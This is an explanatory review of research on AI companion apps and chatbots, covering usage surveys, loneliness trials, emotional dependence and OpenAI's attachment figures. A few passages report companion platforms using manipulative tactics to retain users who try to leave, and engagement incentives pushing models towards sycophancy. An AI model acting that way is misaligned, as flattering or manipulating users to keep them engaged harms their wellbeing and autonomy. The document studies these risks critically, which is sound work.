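# AI companions and emotional dependence as an emerging risk

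## What are AI companions, and why are they called an emerging risk?

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for emotionally engaging conversation, often in the role of friend, partner or confidant. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known apps built for this purpose. General-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are assistants for writing, coding and looking things up, but many people also use them as companions.

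Some researchers, families and governments regard AI companions as a risk to their users. They worry about emotional dependence, in which a user feels a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it, and about loneliness, the feeling of lacking the connection one wants. Researchers measure loneliness by questionnaire. It differs from how much contact a person has, since someone who sees other people often may still feel lonely. A chatbot could plausibly change how lonely a person feels without changing how much contact they have, or the reverse.

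### What the products offer

Replika gives each user one persistent companion and lets them choose its name, appearance and role. Character.AI offers many characters, most of them written by other users, and a person can move between them. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added its own characters to the Grok app. Models of this kind are relationship-seeking AI, meaning that they show personality, simulated emotion and interest in building a bond with the user.

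People get attached to AI companions for understandable reasons. A companion with memory can bring up last week's argument unprompted, as people expect a friend to. Its stable persona gives the user a particular character to return to, and it is available at two in the morning, when friends are asleep. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds that confiding in a chatbot feels safer than confiding in a person, who may judge, misunderstand or feel burdened. Many people have also lacked good listeners. TIME cites 70 studies by the Yale psychologist Marc Brackett in which only about 35% of people recalled having a non-judgmental, compassionate adult around them as children.

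Designers cannot easily reduce the risk of dependence on AI companions without also making them less comforting. Constant availability, emotional mimicry and perfect recall make companions soothing, and the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge blames the same traits for dependence.

General-purpose chatbots count as AI companions because much AI companionship happens on them, often by accident. Shi and colleagues argue that people often drift into it while using a chatbot for something else, and that the usual picture of a lonely person looking for a companion app is largely wrong. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague it is going to, and gets a warm reply. Next time, they may start with the complaint. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit community for AI companionship, where many members had not set out to find a companion,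 and a US survey in which about 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support. Such conversations are a small share of chatbot use, but they are still numerous because people have billions of exchanges with chatbots a day. Shi and colleagues put emotional support at roughly 3% of interactions on ChatGPT and Claude, and *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages.

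### How many people use them

In November 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital released an online survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) that 33% of respondents had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had used it to look up information. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. In most countries, the most common rating was "medium".

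Other surveys give figures from 5% to more than half, mostly because they ask about different things. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) cites a Common Sense Media survey in which just over half of US teenagers used AI companions at least a few times a month and 13% used them daily. One in five said they spent at least as much time with AI companions as with human friends. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, found that 5% of children aged 10 to 17 had ever used Character.AI, the most popular companion app in that age group. That figure is for a single app, whereas the American survey covered the whole category.

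Two estimates for American adults are similar. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) finds that 27% of internet users report significant emotional or social use of AI, and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) estimates that at least 24% of adults use chatbots for therapy and companionship. About half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots for any purpose, according to a Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). For half of teenagers to use companions regularly, most teenage chatbot users would have to do so, which is a reason to treat the higher figures with some care.

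People who have used a companion are not necessarily heavy users. In *Supportive?*, an MIT Media Lab survey of 404 regular users, 15% logged on every day, and more than 90% kept their sessions under an hour. Only 12% said they had turned to the apps to cope with loneliness.

### The argument and its rivals

The case for treating companions as a risk has four steps.

1. Use is large and growing.
2. Companies build or train the products to be engaging, and this fosters attachment.
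3. Attachment displaces human contact, because time and attention given to a chatbot no longer go to people. This is the social displacement hypothesis.
4. Less human contact lowers wellbeing.

The surveys establish that many people use AI companions. They are weaker evidence that use is growing, because no two used the same question, but the makers' user numbers also suggest growth.

The claim about engagement rests partly on incentives. Companies profit from time spent, messages sent and return visits, and Shi and colleagues say that this pressure pushes models towards sycophancy, meaning flattering users and agreeing with them. They add that some companion platforms use manipulative tactics to keep users who try to leave. AIBM describes the core design goal of companions as "attachment rather than efficiency". The case is less clear for general-purpose chatbots. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s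 responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training the company's model to point emotionally reliant users back towards other people, and estimates that this cut unwanted responses by about 80%. This is OpenAI's assessment of its own work, but it suggests that developers can train models to discourage attachment.

A person can be attached to a chatbot without being harmed by it. Researchers reserve the term "problematic use" for compulsive or excessive use that has bad consequences for the user.

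The main concern is displacement, meaning that people confide in AI instead of in other people. Shi and colleagues think this happens through habit. One good experience raises a person's opinion of AI as a listener, so they turn to it again and confide in friends less often. Because confiding deepens friendships, those friendships may then weaken. Their main evidence is a month-long study run with OpenAI, in which daily personal conversations with ChatGPT shifted people's stated preferences away from human confidants. They acknowledge that stated preferences may not match behaviour.

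Zhao and colleagues measured behaviour in a randomised controlled trial. They asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or, as a control group, one day. They assigned people to the two groups by chance so that they could attribute differences in outcome to the length of the break. The fourteen-day group became less lonely relative to the controls (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they went back to using AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02).

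This is good evidence that AI use can crowd out contact with other people. But the effects look modest, the p-values are not far below the usual threshold of 0.05, and participants knew whether they had given up AI. More importantly, 84.4% of them used AI mostly for productivity, and during the two weeks some asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the chatbot. So the trial shows that AI can displace human contact without emotional attachment. Separate evidence is still needed on whether attachment has the same effect.

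The idea that less social contact harms wellbeing predates chatbots, and Gallup's results are consistent with it. Young people with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often, while the quality of online-only friendships made no comparable difference.

Gallup also found that people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The four steps predict this, but two other accounts also predict it or are consistent with it.

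One possible explanation for the correlation is a selection effect. People who are already lonely or unwell may choose to use chatbots more, so the correlation would appear even if chatbots had no effect on them. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI changes their social lives, or whether something else explains both. Safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships are plausible candidates for that other factor. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), a local news report on the November findings, notes that these tracked wellbeing more closely than online habits did.

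The other account is that companions add to human contact. On this view, people talk to a chatbot when they would otherwise have talked to no one, or use it to rehearse a conversation they then have with a person. Short experiments in which companions eased loneliness give this some support. Gallup's finding that 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship also loosely supports it, though people can keep a friend and still see them less than before. The researchers wrote that their data do not establish whether AI companionship supplements human relationships or substitutes for them.

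These accounts are compatible. Lonely people may seek out chatbots and then become lonelier, and the same product may add to one person's social life and reduce another's. An average over all users could easily hide both patterns.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a regular review of the science on general-purpose AI, which governments commissioned at the 2023 AI safety summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, with more than 100 expert authors and an advisory panel that, according to Inside Privacy, includes nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no specific policy recommendations. This edition has a separate box on AI companions, largely because their use grew so fast after the first edition in January 2025. Bengio said they had "spread like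 wildfire", according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*.

Bengio's team classified AI companions under risks to human autonomy, by which they mean the capacity to set goals that reflect one's own values and act on them. A supportive relationship can strengthen that capacity by giving people confidence. The concern is that a companion may instead shape a person's beliefs or social surroundings in ways that narrow independent choice, for instance by encouraging addictive behaviour or creating dependence. Poor mental health is also relevant because it affects how well people form accurate beliefs and act on their values. On this view, a user could be content with a companion and still have lost some autonomy.

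They define emotional dependence as involving intense emotional need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and patterns of thought and feeling such as self-deception and persistent negative feelings. Merely missing the chatbot would not qualify. They write that there is evidence that a subset of users have developed this pathological dependence or are at risk of it.

They judge the evidence on effects to be early and mixed. Some studies link heavy companion use with more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with people. Others find that chatbots reduce loneliness, or find no measurable effect on dependence or social health. One study is cited as evidence on both sides, which suggests how much the effects depend on the user, the chatbot's design and the amount of use. The team also found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem,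 though they think people with existing vulnerabilities may both use AI more and be more easily harmed by it.

Newspaper coverage left out some of this caution. The Irish Examiner's *People more lonely and using AI chatbots as companions, says report* said that companion use "is making some more lonely". That is a causal claim, but the studies linking companion use to greater loneliness report associations, as Bengio's team describes them.

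The team most wants better data. Companies hold the records of real conversations, and outside researchers rarely see them. There are few longitudinal studies, which measure the same people two or more times, so it is hard to tell a passing adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change. Researchers also have not agreed on how to define or measure autonomy in people's dealings with AI.

The United Nations panel, a separate body of scientists that the General Assembly set up in 2025, addressed the same subject five months later and sounded more alarmed. Its members credit companions with "meaningful benefits", including short-term relief from loneliness comparable to that from human interaction. But they also describe significant risks of dependency, manipulation and harm in a crisis, and refer to documented cases of serious harm, including death. They are as cautious as Bengio's team about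 long-run effects, because existing evidence captures snapshots rather than how effects accumulate over time. The two reviews are not fully independent, since Bengio co-chairs the panel and it cites the earlier report.

### OpenAI's figures

The most-quoted numbers on attachment come from an October 2025 post by OpenAI. The company estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A separate estimate put possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07% of weekly users.

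Bengio's team estimated the number of people only for the psychosis figure. Their estimate of about 490,000 people, or 0.07% of weekly users, implies a total of 700 million weekly users. The attachment figure, 0.15%, would then be about 1.05 million people.

Some writers have since matched a percentage with the wrong number of users. *The Emotional Implications of the AI Risk Report 2026* (2026), a column on the site QOSHE, gives the share of increasingly dependent users as 0.15% and their number as roughly 490,000, which is less than half the correct number. The Irish Examiner's list of takeaways keeps the two figures separate. The 0.15% is also easy to confuse with another figure because OpenAI, in the same post, gives the same percentage for users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The two categories overlap, so adding them would count some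 people twice.

These signals come from what people type and are not diagnoses. OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For example, if the true rate of heightened attachment were 0.05%, a system that caught every case but wrongly flagged one in a thousand other people would report a rate of 0.15%. Two out of three people flagged would be false alarms. The system would also miss anyone who depends on ChatGPT but never writes anything that shows it. OpenAI looked for potential signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is a looser standard than the craving and submission in Bengio's definition. The 1.05 million is therefore a rough count of people whose messages were flagged in one week of 2025, and the number who are emotionally dependent could be well above or below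 it.

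## Do AI companions make people less lonely or more lonely?

People usually feel less lonely right after talking to an AI companion. Longer studies have not found that this relief builds up, and in the largest trial, a month of personal conversations with AI left people lonelier. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured loneliness at different times and compared the chatbot with different things.

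### Relief after a conversation

The early evidence came from users' own accounts. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. The students were lonelier than typical students but still felt well supported, and about 30 of them (3%) said that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. That is a large benefit if they are right, but the survey had no control group, so nobody knows how many would have recovered anyway. Students who found the app useless had also probably stopped using it.

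The strongest case for companions comes from the experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). One experiment randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes texting with a chatbot, texting with another person, watching YouTube or sitting alone with their thoughts. They rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points among the 54 people who texted with the chatbot and by 7.1 among the 46 who texted with a person. The 3.1-point fall among those who watched YouTube was not statistically significant, and those who sat alone became 4.9 points lonelier. The chatbot users had expected to feel lonelier afterwards than they did, which makes it less likely that they were just reporting what they had hoped for.

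The claim that a chatbot relieves loneliness as well as a person comes from this study. But its groups of about 50 people were too small to establish that the two are equally good. The researchers also excluded about half of their recruits for failing a comprehension check, though the results held when those people were included. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3, which is primitive by current standards, so the study may understate how well newer chatbots relieve loneliness.

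In a second experiment, which lasted a week, 314 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day, while 362 controls only rated their loneliness once a day. Average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it, and ratings after a session were significantly lower than the controls' on four of the seven days. But the controls also became less lonely over the week, by about 1.4 points a day, compared with 0.9 in the chatbot group. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-ins may themselves have felt caring. So the chatbot helped each day, but there is no sign that the help accumulated. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the effect as "momentary reductions".

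The team concluded that talking to a chatbot reduces loneliness because it makes people feel heard. They randomly assigned 1,381 people to one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4 but with different instructions. The warm companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a businesslike assistant by 2.1, while a bot limited to grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion had no significant effect. Average ratings of feeling heard were 71, 25 and 12 out of 100, respectively. In the statistical analysis, feeling heard explained far more of the difference in loneliness than the chatbot's competence did. However, people gave these ratings at the same time as they reported their loneliness, so those who already felt better may have judged the chatbot more generously. The finding that the warm chatbot brought more relief than the neutral one doesn't depend on that analysis, because it comes from the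 random assignment.

### How the comparison changes the answer

In a two-week study, texting a person reduced loneliness much more than texting a chatbot did. Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a fellow student every day, to text a chatbot called Sam, or to write a one-sentence journal entry. Li's team had designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in, as a caring friend would. From before the study to day 15, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Only the fall in the peer group was statistically significant.

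Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that students' negative feelings eased right after a chat with Sam, much as they did after texting a person. Sam's messages also contained more empathy than the human partners' messages, but the students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it, and that a chatbot never gives them the chance. This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

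A simpler explanation is that a student on the same campus might become a real friend, and can invite someone to a study group. The pairs had also met briefly in person before they began texting, and a third of the students in this group exchanged contact details at the end. The trial may therefore have measured the value of meeting a potential friend more than the value of human conversation itself. Both results could easily be right, since the human partner in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues was an anonymous stranger whom participants had no reason to expect to meet again. Participants in that experiment also rated their loneliness as soon as the conversation ended.

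The control group matters just as much. If Li had compared Sam with nothing, a 2% fall in loneliness might have looked like a small success, but it looks like no effect when compared with writing a sentence a day in a journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which college students with a wellness-oriented companion did better than students without the app. This comparison cannot separate the companion's effect from the effect of starting any new daily routine or expecting to feel better.

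Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games, a control activity that was about as absorbing but not social. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness or on social health, measured by a questionnaire about belonging and satisfaction with one's social life. If the groups were of similar size, a simple comparison between them would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a large effect in either direction, but weak evidence against a small one.

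Guingrich and Graziano also looked at who was most affected. People who wanted company more tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a greater impact on their relationships. The researchers say this may be cause for concern. However, their measure of impact counts distance from neutral, so someone who thought Replika greatly helped their friendships would score the same as someone who thought it greatly harmed them.

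The right comparison depends on what the person would otherwise be doing. Li's trial is the relevant one for a student who could text a classmate instead. Someone awake at night with nobody to call would more likely be sitting alone, and the chatbot looks much better in that comparison.

### A month of personal conversations

In the largest trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of 12,365 French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, and the other half to carry on as usual. Compared with the control group, the people who talked to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood, and they ate more dinners alone. They also spent less time in person with friends and family (Osmonbekov, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*,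 2026), even though they found the conversations pleasant.

This is the best evidence that talking to AI can make people lonelier, because participants were randomly assigned to do it and the sample was very large. But a sample that large can also detect very small effects. In their preregistered plan, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), Fréget and colleagues expected 8,000 people to finish, enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. The harm could therefore be real but slight for most people. A slight harm would also fit the results of the two smaller trials, since neither Li nor Guingrich and Graziano had enough participants to detect one.

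The French result has other limits. People who talk to an AI because a researcher asked them to may respond differently from people who choose to. The control group also had no new task, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of dwelling on personal matters every day. A third group writing about the same matters in a diary would have helped.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. They found no significant differences in loneliness between the groups, but they had no group that went without a chatbot.

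### A year of ordinary use

No trial has lasted a year, so year-long evidence comes from surveys that followed people who chose how much to use chatbots. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, notes that 979 of them completed all four surveys and between 26% and 30% reported social use of chatbots at any one time. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as looking for company.

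Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt and with a broader measure of social connection. On the single question, people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. On the broader measure, feeling less connected also predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

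In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn says the results differ because the broader measure reflects a fairly stable self-image, which a new technology would not be expected to reshape, whereas feelings of isolation shift more easily. She may be right, but a single question is also a noisy measure, and a link that appears on one of two outcomes in an exploratory analysis may well not replicate. Folk told 404 Media that the effect was small and warned against calling it a "spiral", since other changes in people's lives could make them both lonelier and keener on chatbots. The study supports the selection effect more firmly than the harm, because the selection effect appeared on both measures.

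Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions*, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. They measured general wellbeing, with loneliness as one of six items. They found no significant direct link between initial use and wellbeing a year later, after adjusting for initial wellbeing and later use.

They did find an indirect link. People who used the app more at the start tended to be using it more a year later, and those using it more by then had slightly lower wellbeing at that point. When the two steps are multiplied together, a person whose use at the start was one standard deviation higher than another's would be predicted to have wellbeing roughly 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later through this path. Nobody would notice a difference that small in their own life, but the average could hide larger effects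 on a few people.

Even this small link may not be causal. Later use and later wellbeing were measured in the same survey, so people may have turned to the app because their year had gone badly. About 63% of participants also dropped out, largely because they had left the website where Zhang and colleagues recruited them. Heavier users, the people the debate is mostly about, were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for dropout statistically, but they acknowledge that this cannot remove bias from factors they did not observe.

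### Does time with a chatbot replace time with people?

Zhang and colleagues also tested social displacement in their follow-up, and they report that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing. People who used the app more at follow-up spent less time with others in person (β between −0.14 and −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (β of about 0.15). Multiplying these coefficients gives an indirect association through in-person contact of roughly −0.02.

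There are two reasons to doubt that this shows displacement. First, Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only at follow-up, in the same survey as chatbot use and wellbeing, so the data cannot show which changed first. Someone who moved to a new city and lost touch with friends might then have started talking to Character.AI more, which would produce the same pattern. Second, "mainly" seems too strong. After they accounted for in-person contact, the remaining link between use and wellbeing was −0.05 or −0.06. That was not statistically significant, but it is more than twice the size of the part that ran through in-person contact, so on these estimates displacement would account for less than a third of the total.

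The French trial is much better evidence for displacement, because talking to AI came first and the researchers controlled who was asked to do it. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI saw others more, but most of them had used it for work. The French participants had personal conversations with AI, and their contact with other people fell. Both trials rely on participants' own reports of their social lives. Still, the results agree even though one trial had people give up AI and the other had them talk to it, which makes it fairly likely that AI use can reduce human contact.

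How this happens is less clear. A daily conversation can be short, and it seems unlikely to keep someone from having dinner with friends. Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some AI conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, making a person slightly less inclined to go out or call someone. If so, what the chatbot encourages people to do next could matter more than how long they spend with it.

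Chatbots can also encourage people to talk to each other. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which Dunn and colleagues asked participants to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI, and the other half used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. This is a narrow use of a chatbot and quite different from companionship, but it shows that talking to an AI need not reduce how much people talk to other people.

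### Who benefits and who is at risk

One argument is that the risks fall on isolated people, while people with plenty of friends can enjoy a chatbot without losing anything. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a vicious circle in which people with few connections are drawn to intense companion use, which further reduces their contact with others and makes them lonelier.

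That article is based on an earlier study by the same Stanford team, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The study surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chat histories. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". People who used the app mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing (β = −0.48), especially if they used it intensively or confided in their chatbot a great deal. Among all users, however, more intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing.

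The finding on confiding stands out because people who confide in other people tend to feel better. Confiding in a chatbot may be bad for people, perhaps because the chatbot cannot confide in return. But the finding could also be a selection effect, since people in distress have more to confide.

Stanford HAI's headline goes further than the study's data support. The study found that people with smaller social networks were somewhat more likely to use Character.AI for companionship, but a vicious circle also requires that this use leave isolated people worse off. If it harmed them more than others, the usual link between having few friends and having low wellbeing should be stronger among companionship users. Zhang and colleagues tested for this and found no evidence of it. They also didn't find that the link was weaker, as it should be if chatbots made up for missing friends. Only about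 130 people gave companionship as their main use, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

Dunn thinks the opposite pattern is possible. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Dunn points out that students have many chances to meet people, so companions might be more useful to isolated people such as the elderly. A pilot programme in New York provides a little evidence for this. According to Osmonbekov, nearly 1,000 older adults in the programme talked to an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. If the pilot had no comparison group, though, that decline is hard to interpret, because the controls in the week-long experiment became less lonely just by answering questions every day.

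Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but should not replace proper meals. Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people. The trials so far provide little evidence about this group because they mostly recruited students or the general public, and the average student in Li's trial rarely felt very isolated at the start.

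## Do chatbots cause emotional dependence?

Chatbots can make people feel attached to them, and a friendlier personality strengthens the attachment. Experiments have not shown that chatbots cause dependence serious enough to disrupt a person's life. People who use chatbots heavily report more dependence, but whatever led them to choose heavy use may also explain the dependence.

Much of the evidence comes from two studies that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released together in March 2025. One examined how people were already using ChatGPT, and the other was a randomised trial.

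### Emotional conversations on ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion. To protect privacy, the team used 25 automated classifiers instead of human readers. Each classifier had a language model answer one question about a conversation, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name such as "honey". Five broad classifiers looked for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, dependence and language about self-worth. When one of these found a match, narrower classifiers checked for details such as whether the user was seeking support or expressing affection.

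This method explains why press reports give different counts. The team made about 36 million classifications of the 3 million conversations, about 12 per conversation. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) refers to "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", which probably means the classifications. OpenAI ran this analysis itself and kept only the classifiers' labels, but Gizmodo repeated the figure and wrote that OpenAI had turned the interactions over to MIT.

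Emotional use was concentrated in a small group. Phang and colleagues studied about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken conversation feature. Each had been among its 1,000 most active users on at least one day. Most of them almost never triggered most of the classifiers for emotional use. The tenth who triggered them most did so regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Since everyone in this sample was already a heavy user, that top tenth is a tiny share of all ChatGPT users, which fits OpenAI's later estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment.

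Phang and colleagues followed these heavy users for up to three months. Emotional use of ChatGPT mostly stayed level or declined, but it rose in a small group. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or events in those people's lives had caused the rise.

The researchers also surveyed users and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 from heavy voice users and 2,333 from a random sample of voice users. The heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group considered it a friend. The survey may have missed many voice users because it appeared as an optional pop-up on the ChatGPT website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. The responses also helped to check the classifiers. Among about 400 people with both survey answers and enough English conversations,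 those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often.

Ordinary usage data can be misleading, as a comparison of voice and text shows. In a separate sample of about 400,000 conversations, most classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But the MIT trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, found no clear sign that talking aloud makes people more emotional with a chatbot. Phang and colleagues think that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice, which would make the difference in the usage data a selection effect.

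### A month with ChatGPT

The MIT trial randomly assigned participants to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (personal, non-personal or any topic they liked), making nine groups of about 109 people each. One personal prompt asked ChatGPT to help the user reflect on a treasured memory, and one non-personal prompt was about budgeting. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and averaged 5.32 minutes a day, so the trial tested light use. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled finished it, and those who left may have differed from those who stayed.

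The researchers measured four outcomes by questionnaire: loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, socialising from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence and problematic use each from 1 to 5. They first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the trial's first week, so any dependence that formed in the first few days would have counted as part of a person's starting level.

The trial's conclusions changed between versions. The original paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reported effects of both voice and topic. According to Phang and colleagues' summary of those results, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, after adjusting for how long they used the chatbot. With longer use, the neutral voice was linked to less socialising and more problematic use. People assigned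 personal topics were lonelier but less dependent than those assigned open-ended conversations. The revised abstract reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes.

The revised reading is more convincing, partly because adjusting for time spent can undo the benefits of randomisation. The assigned chatbot may affect how long people use it. For example, the heaviest tenth of users came most often from the group whose chatbot had an engaging voice and no set topic. Someone who talks to a dull chatbot for twenty minutes a day may well be more isolated than someone who talks to a charming one for just as long, so comparing people with equal usage no longer compares groups formed by chance.

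The original analysis that found the effects also seems to have counted each person about five times. It had 4,896 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of separate observations it relied on, but only 981 people finished the trial, and five times 981 is 4,905. Unless the analysis accounted for repeated observations of the same person, it would have made the results look more certain than they were. It is unclear whether this is why Fang and colleagues changed their conclusion, but another analysis in the original paper had already found no significant effects of the conditions.

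### Why heavy users did worse

One finding survived the revision. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

This is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. The trial randomly assigned which chatbot people used and what they discussed, but people chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. A breakup in the second week, for example, could make someone both lonelier and more eager to talk to ChatGPT, and adjusting for how lonely they were at the start would not correct for that. Folk and Dunn's year-long survey on loneliness has the same limitation.

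The link between time spent with the chatbot and these outcomes is also fairly weak across the whole group. In Phang and colleagues' analysis, the correlation between time spent and change in socialising was −0.217, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation. In the original paper, Fang and colleagues expressed daily use in standard deviations but left the outcomes in scale points. On the five-point scales for dependence and problematic use, a coefficient of 0.106 therefore means an increase of about a tenth of a point for each extra standard deviation of use. The heaviest users showed significant increases in dependence and problematic use, so the average understates what happened to them.

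The trial's null result is also hard to interpret because every group used a chatbot. If all nine versions of ChatGPT had made people equally dependent, the trial would have found no difference between them. Participants as a whole became less lonely and socialised less over the month, but nobody knows whether they would have done so without the chatbot. Phang and colleagues say they would add a group without AI if they ran the trial again.

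*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) describes a smaller 2024 experiment by Chandra and colleagues that did include a comparison group. They asked 89 people to use a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, on subjects such as personal struggles and stress, while another 60 people used AI and the internet as usual. The first group became more attached to the AI, but neither group reported a measurable increase in dependence. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a small increase, or a large one in a handful of participants.

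### Making a chatbot more or less friendly

The best evidence that a chatbot's behaviour causes attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), an experiment that varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged users to bond with it. The researchers, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 3,534 British adults. They asked 2,028 of them to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 talked to it once and answered questions again about a month later.

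Kirk and colleagues controlled the chatbot's friendliness with a steering vector, which is a change to the lists of numbers a language model uses internally to represent text. They derived it from thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and eager to bond and the other cool and formal, so that it made warm replies more likely. Adding the vector as the model wrote made it friendlier, and subtracting it made it colder. They tested five settings from −1 to +1. The steering was also hard to override. In simulated conversations where a user asked the chatbot to change its style, the steered model hardly changed, whereas models given only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

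Kirk and colleagues aimed to distinguish liking, the pleasure a person gets from something, from wanting, the urge to continue with it. The two usually go together, but addiction researchers have found that they can diverge, as when a smoker craves cigarettes without enjoying them much any more.

In the first session, people rated the friendly chatbots about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to about 4 points, because ratings of the friendly chatbots had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. People never found the friendly chatbots more helpful.

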